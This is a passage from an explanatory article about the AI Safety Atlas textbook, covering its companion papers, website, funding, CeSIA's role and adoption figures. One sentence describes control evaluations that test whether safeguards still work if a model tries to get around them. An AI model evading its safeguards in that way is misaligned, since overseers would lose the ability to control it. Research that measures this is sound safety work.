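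The earlier paper, *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, May 2025), is related to chapter 5 in the same way. It divides evaluations by what they measure, how they measure it, and how the results fit into wider safety frameworks. Under what they measure, it separates a model's capabilities from its propensities (what it tends to do by default) and from control (whether safeguards still work if the model tries to get around them). In the forum post *[Paper] Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie offered the same text as a paper, as a Google Doc open to comments, and on the Atlas website.

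The two papers are the chapters on which the team had first tried its AI-assisted method, put into a form that academics can cite, so anyone who cites both a paper and its chapter is citing the same source twice.

Outside experts have not necessarily checked every detail of the chapters in paper format. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, attributes the 1986 Challenger disaster to a missing O-ring seal. The seal was in place, but it failed in the cold. The mistake does not affect the argument, and it could have come from a person or from the software, but a specialist editor would probably have caught it.

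### The site in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the Atlas home page offered text, video, interactive exercises and discussion guides. By October, people who wanted to start a course could also ask CeSIA for help with the curriculum and for certificates with the CeSIA and Atlas names on them. Requirements varied, but students typically had to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the textbook and submit a project.

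There is less evidence for 2026. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, listed the site as active in July 2026, with a "textbook, courses, guides, videos, and more". The entry's wording comes from the site, so it shows that the Atlas was still online but not how much of it was up to date.

The Turing Seminar now uses the Atlas, which grew out of it. CeSIA describes a recent version of the seminar at the two ENS schools as a course built on Atlas materials, with seven two-hour sessions and a project. The original had ten sessions. Segerie lists the Atlas as the seminar's textbook in his 2026 CV.

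## Why one textbook, who paid for it and how CeSIA came to publish it

AISF was free and already used at universities in several countries, so the textbook team had to explain in their 2024 Manifund proposal why anyone needed another introduction to the subject. They drew mostly on what they had seen as teachers and as members of AISF groups.

### The case against a list of links

Their main complaint was that a link on a syllabus usually led to more reading than the linked post itself. Research posts require background that newcomers lack, so newcomers click through to other posts, which require still more background and contain more links. The team called this a "descending whirlpool of blog posts", and their own students had complained about it. A curator can reduce the problem by adding notes and easier readings, as BlueDot Impact did in 2023. But the people who wrote the linked posts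 still didn't know what the student had read the week before.

Those authors also use different words for closely related ideas. Students meet "reward misspecification", "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming", and have to work out whether these are four problems or one. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians often state the same insight in their own terms. According to the team, even researchers lose time in discussions because of this confusion.

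A textbook can define each term once and use it consistently. But the terms are not all synonyms, since specification gaming, for instance, is a result of reward misspecification. Students who go on to read research papers will meet all the terms, so they need a guide to the differences as much as a single vocabulary. The team promised both definitions and comparisons, though a good glossary could have given AISF students much of the same help for far less work.

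The team also blamed the readings for people dropping out. Grey had seen AISF groups start with 10 to 12 people, lose half of them by the fourth week and end with two or three regulars. People most often complained that they could not keep up, or that the advertised reading times were far too low.

This is one person's account of a handful of groups. The groups were about twice the size Ngo had planned for, so they may not have been typical. People also leave free courses because of exams, jobs and loss of interest, which a better text would not change. The team gave no drop-out figures for groups using the textbook, and their own courses would be a poor test, since seminar students wanted credit and bootcamp participants lived in the same house as their teachers.

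To address this, the team planned to let people read at different depths, with a one-page summary of each chapter, a paragraph on each section, and algorithms and proofs in appendices. MIT AI Alignment dealt with the same problem more simply by assigning no work between meetings.

As evidence that students wanted a single text, the team reported that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials. They did not say how many people they asked, or how. An early French camp had about 18 participants, so the figure could come from a very small group. Participants had also spent ten days with teachers connected to the book, and may have read little of BlueDot's materials. The team reported no test of what participants had learned, so even a reliable figure would show only which text they preferred.

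Better evidence comes from people the authors didn't know. AISF groups in Germany and Russia chose to use the draft even though they had the original reading list for free. The authors found out only when the groups wrote to thank them. A facilitator in Moscow called them "a lifesaver".

By the team's count, BlueDot accepted roughly 200 of more than 1,200 applicants, and the rest could only read the list on their own. A self-contained text is much more useful to them than to someone with a good facilitator. This is the most convincing reason for a textbook, but the proposal mentions it only in passing.

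### Research debt

To support these complaints, the team summarised a more general argument from Olah and Carter (2017) in their 2025 Manifund proposal. A writer can work hard on an explanation so that readers understand it easily, or do the minimum and leave them to struggle. Olah and Carter call this balance of effort "interpretive labor". When writers keep doing the minimum, a field builds up "research debt", and each newcomer has to work out the same ideas again. Some people give up, or specialise before they see how the parts of the field connect. Researchers may also forget ideas and later rediscover them.

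The number of readers matters because a writer explains an idea once, while every reader has to understand it. If an explanation takes *W* hours to write and saves each of *N* readers *s* hours, it saves time overall when *N* × *s* exceeds *W*. At the team's minimum of 20 hours for upgrading a section, saving 21 readers an hour each would be enough.

The calculation is closer for the whole book. Six months of full-time writing is about 1,000 hours, and the team had already put in seven or eight months of unpaid work. Their own example of one hour saved per person comes to 400 hours for the 400 students they reported in early 2025, which would not cover even the six months. Saving each student three hours would cover the six months, and that seems quite achievable for a book of nine chapters.

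But the team also claimed that every hour they invested "saves hundreds of collective hours down the line". At that rate, 1,000 hours of writing would save at least 200,000 hours. The AISF course takes about 30 hours, so nearly 7,000 people would each have to save as much time as the whole course takes. The basic argument for clear explanations holds without a claim this large.

Distillation (rewriting scattered research as one clear explanation) is useful, but few people do it. The team thought this was because researchers get more credit for new results, and because there is no clear career path for people who explain other people's results. Their example was Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new papers until Shah became busy with research. Its last issue was almost two years old when they wrote.

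The team's 2025 budget complicates this. To justify the salary they requested, they listed comparable jobs at BlueDot, Epoch AI, MIRI and other organisations, with pay from about €57,000 to €190,000, so organisations were evidently willing to pay people to explain AI safety. But several of these were communications jobs, and someone hired to publicise one organisation's work may not have time to write a textbook covering the whole field.

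### What a reading list does better

When a textbook replaces a reading list, students learn about all the research from the same authors instead of reading the original work of people who disagree with each other. The authors' mistakes and omissions then reach every class that uses the book.

Alejandro Acelas's criticism of the talk on the Risks chapter shows how this can happen. Besides the study of flawed plans for obtaining a pathogen, the speaker had described 36 teams of students who managed to order the Spanish flu virus. Acelas pointed out that the speaker hadn't mentioned that a world-renowned expert advised the teams on getting past the suppliers' checks, or that anyone who received the fragments would still have had to assemble them in a laboratory. Both omissions made the danger sound more immediate than the studies did, and a student sent to the studies themselves might have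 noticed this.

Acelas still thought the talk was good and preferred giving one like it at ML4Good to giving none, but he did not want it to be participants' only perspective on the future of AI. That is a good argument for using the Atlas alongside other readings.

A list is also easier to keep current, since replacing an old paper in a textbook means rewriting the passage and checking whatever depends on it. The team called the speed of the field "a big risk" and worried that the book would go out of date faster than they could update it by hand. They hoped their AI research tools would solve this. If the tools fell short, they would have to cover less or raise money for more writers. They also admitted that text might not be the best way to teach the subject, and that adding videos, translations and courses could leave them doing everything badly.

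Their attitude to BlueDot softened between the two proposals. In 2024 they hoped BlueDot's AISF course would adopt the book as its textbook. In 2025 they praised BlueDot for choosing the best existing explanations and presented the Atlas as a base for other people's courses. Segerie had also benefited from BlueDot's practice of linking to existing work, since its interpretability curriculum already included some of his writing.

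### The other textbook

AI safety already had a textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. It covers safety engineering, collective action problems (where everyone acts sensibly but the group still does badly) and governance, as well as the safety of single AI systems. It groups catastrophic risks into malicious use, arms races, failures within organisations, and rogue AI. Hendrycks wrote it for people from any academic background.

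In 2024 the Atlas team described their book as more technical than Hendrycks's. They wanted readers to finish it ready to start engineering or research, and noted that Hendrycks gave single-agent safety one chapter, mostly about risks. In 2025 they added that his book covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in one subsection, while theirs gives each a chapter. The Atlas does have chapters on evaluations and interpretability, but it has none on monitoring.

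The comparison is most accurate for chapters 6 to 9 of the Atlas, on technical problems. The chapters on risks and governance cover many of the same topics as Hendrycks's book. As the team broadened the Atlas, it became more like Hendrycks's book, with which they had contrasted it.

### Kidd's grant

The project's first substantial funding was a $39,000 grant from Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS mentoring programme. He made it through Manifund, which gives selected people a budget to distribute as they see fit and calls the resulting grants "regrants". On 3 April 2025, Kidd's Manifund page showed the grant as 11 months old, so he made it in late April or May 2024. In November 2026 it was still the largest donation listed there.

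Three smaller donations brought the total to $41,070, which Segerie withdrew from his own Manifund account. At the time of the proposal, the team thought the book was about half finished and needed another six months. That was a little optimistic, since three chapters were still unfinished when Grey posted his later update.

Kidd's main reason was that Grey could not start working on the book full-time until he had six months of funding, and Kidd wanted him to start immediately. Kidd also thought the field should grow 10 to 100 times larger over the next 10 to 20 years, and that student groups needed ready-made courses to help this happen. He liked that the book would be free and openly licensed, and saw no reason for BlueDot and CAIS to be the only organisations in the area.

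But Kidd did not know Grey or the proposed editor, Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University, very well, and he recommended adding editors with experience in AI safety strategy and governance. Another Manifund commenter seconded the recommendation. Kidd also wondered whether the project should become a wiki once a first version existed, and expected it to need a permanent home and long-term funding.

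The team acted on some of this advice. Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, became a contributing author, which helped with governance, though Martinet was a colleague and not an outside editor. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, joined Corruble as an adviser. The team let anyone comment on the drafts but kept control of the text instead of making the book a wiki. This seems a sensible compromise for a book that had promised consistent definitions.

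Kidd funded the book partly because he thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to, but it did. The AI Safety Atlas team names Open Philanthropy as the project's funder on its home page, and wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy and Kidd had paid for the first six months. The team did not publish the amount. CeSIA described the textbook in late 2024 as funded mainly by Kidd, so Open Philanthropy had probably given less than he had by then.

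### CeSIA takes over

CeSIA dates its creation to March 2024, shortly before Kidd's grant, but a separate fundraising page on Manifund gives May 2024 and names EffiSciences as the founder. Segerie moved from the EffiSciences AI unit to run the new centre, and brought the seminar, the bootcamps and the unfinished book with him. CeSIA wrote that it "began our work by creating the ML4Good bootcamps", although the bootcamps started two years before CeSIA existed.

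The book came to CeSIA because its authors worked there or with people who did. Kidd's money went through Segerie's personal account, but the team made its 2025 request through CeSIA's account.

CeSIA had much broader plans than EffiSciences, the group it came from, which had meant to leave most policy work to others. CeSIA advised French officials, contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and built a test for the safeguards around language models. By late 2024 it had eight employees and three freelancers. Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several other donors supported it, some funding general costs and others particular projects.

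This gave the Atlas an institution behind it, but that support was not necessarily secure. CeSIA warned in 2024 that it might narrow its focus. In his 2026 CV, Segerie describes a seven-person team with three "strategic tracks": French policy, European policy and international agreements. He lists the Atlas separately, as a book he co-wrote and directs. The CV is written largely for policy readers and may understate the teaching, but education no longer seems to be CeSIA's main activity.

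### The 2025 request

In early 2025 the team asked for more money. They had one full-time member, who did everything from writing to web development, and they offered donors four budgets:

| Budget | Period | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| €47,000 | 6 months | One full-time person, improvements to four chapters and a pilot video |
| €94,000 | 12 months | Improvements to all nine chapters, one new chapter and at least four videos |
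| €134,000 | 12 months | A second new chapter, contractors, a Chinese translation and one round of courses with paid facilitators |
| €183,000 | 12 months | A third new chapter, more translations, three rounds of courses and printed copies |

The details of the largest budget were unsettled. The team promised five translations in one part of the Manifund proposal and three languages in another.

The request appears to have raised nothing through Manifund's regranting programme. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, none of them to the Atlas. A comment on Kidd's page, apparently his own, calls the Atlas "awesome" and encourages further donations, but his list shows no second grant. In June 2025, CeSIA's Manifund account showed no payment for the project from anyone.

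Donors may have given money elsewhere. The team published two papers and a new home page that year, so they either found other funding or did some of the work without it.

### Who uses the Atlas

In early 2025 the team reported that more than 400 students had adopted the book "in just six months". The courses they listed total 460 to 480 students, but the figures for the two largest are per year. Grey had given all the figures per year in an earlier update on Manifund, so the six-month claim looks too strong.

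The AI Safety Atlas's *Impact* page gives newer figures, from around mid-2025. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Course | Connection to the authors | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | Segerie founded it | 250 a year | 250 a year |
| ENS Ulm and Paris-Saclay | The authors' own seminar | About 100 a year | About 100 a year |
| AI Safety Collab | Outside programme | About 80 | Over 300 in one quarter |
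| UBC, Vancouver | Outside student group | 30–50 | 30–50 per cohort |

At first, about three-quarters of these students took courses that Segerie had started. By mid-2025, roughly half were in the outside groups, and almost all the growth had come from AI Safety Collab. The number of students could therefore fall sharply if that one programme chose another text.

Outside adoption is also the better measure of quality, since Segerie was always likely to teach from his own book. AI Safety Collab and the group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) both chose to use it again after trying it. Thorsteinson, the Vancouver organiser, called it the best and most up-to-date systematic introduction he knew. The Atlas thanks him, so he was not a complete outsider, but he was free to choose another textbook.

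The team's headline figures are harder to check. The AI Safety Atlas *Impact* page puts the number of students at more than 1,000, but the courses listed there add up to about 700. The larger number may include students from previous years. The page's figure of 7,300 independent readers is a full-year projection based on web traffic. By April 2026, a Manifund user named charbel raphael, presumably Segerie, claimed "thousands of students a year" while asking another project not to use the Atlas name. Segerie's CV from the same year still gives "1,000+ students worldwide".

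Readers also rated the chapters. In early 2025, the newer ones averaged 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7. The target was 4.5 for how well readers felt they understood the material and how likely they were to recommend it. The team took the gap between newer and older chapters as a sign that their writing had improved. They may be right, but they did not say how many people rated each chapter, and some topics are easier to enjoy than others. The older chapters' low score also helped the team's case for funding, because they were asking for money to rewrite those chapters.
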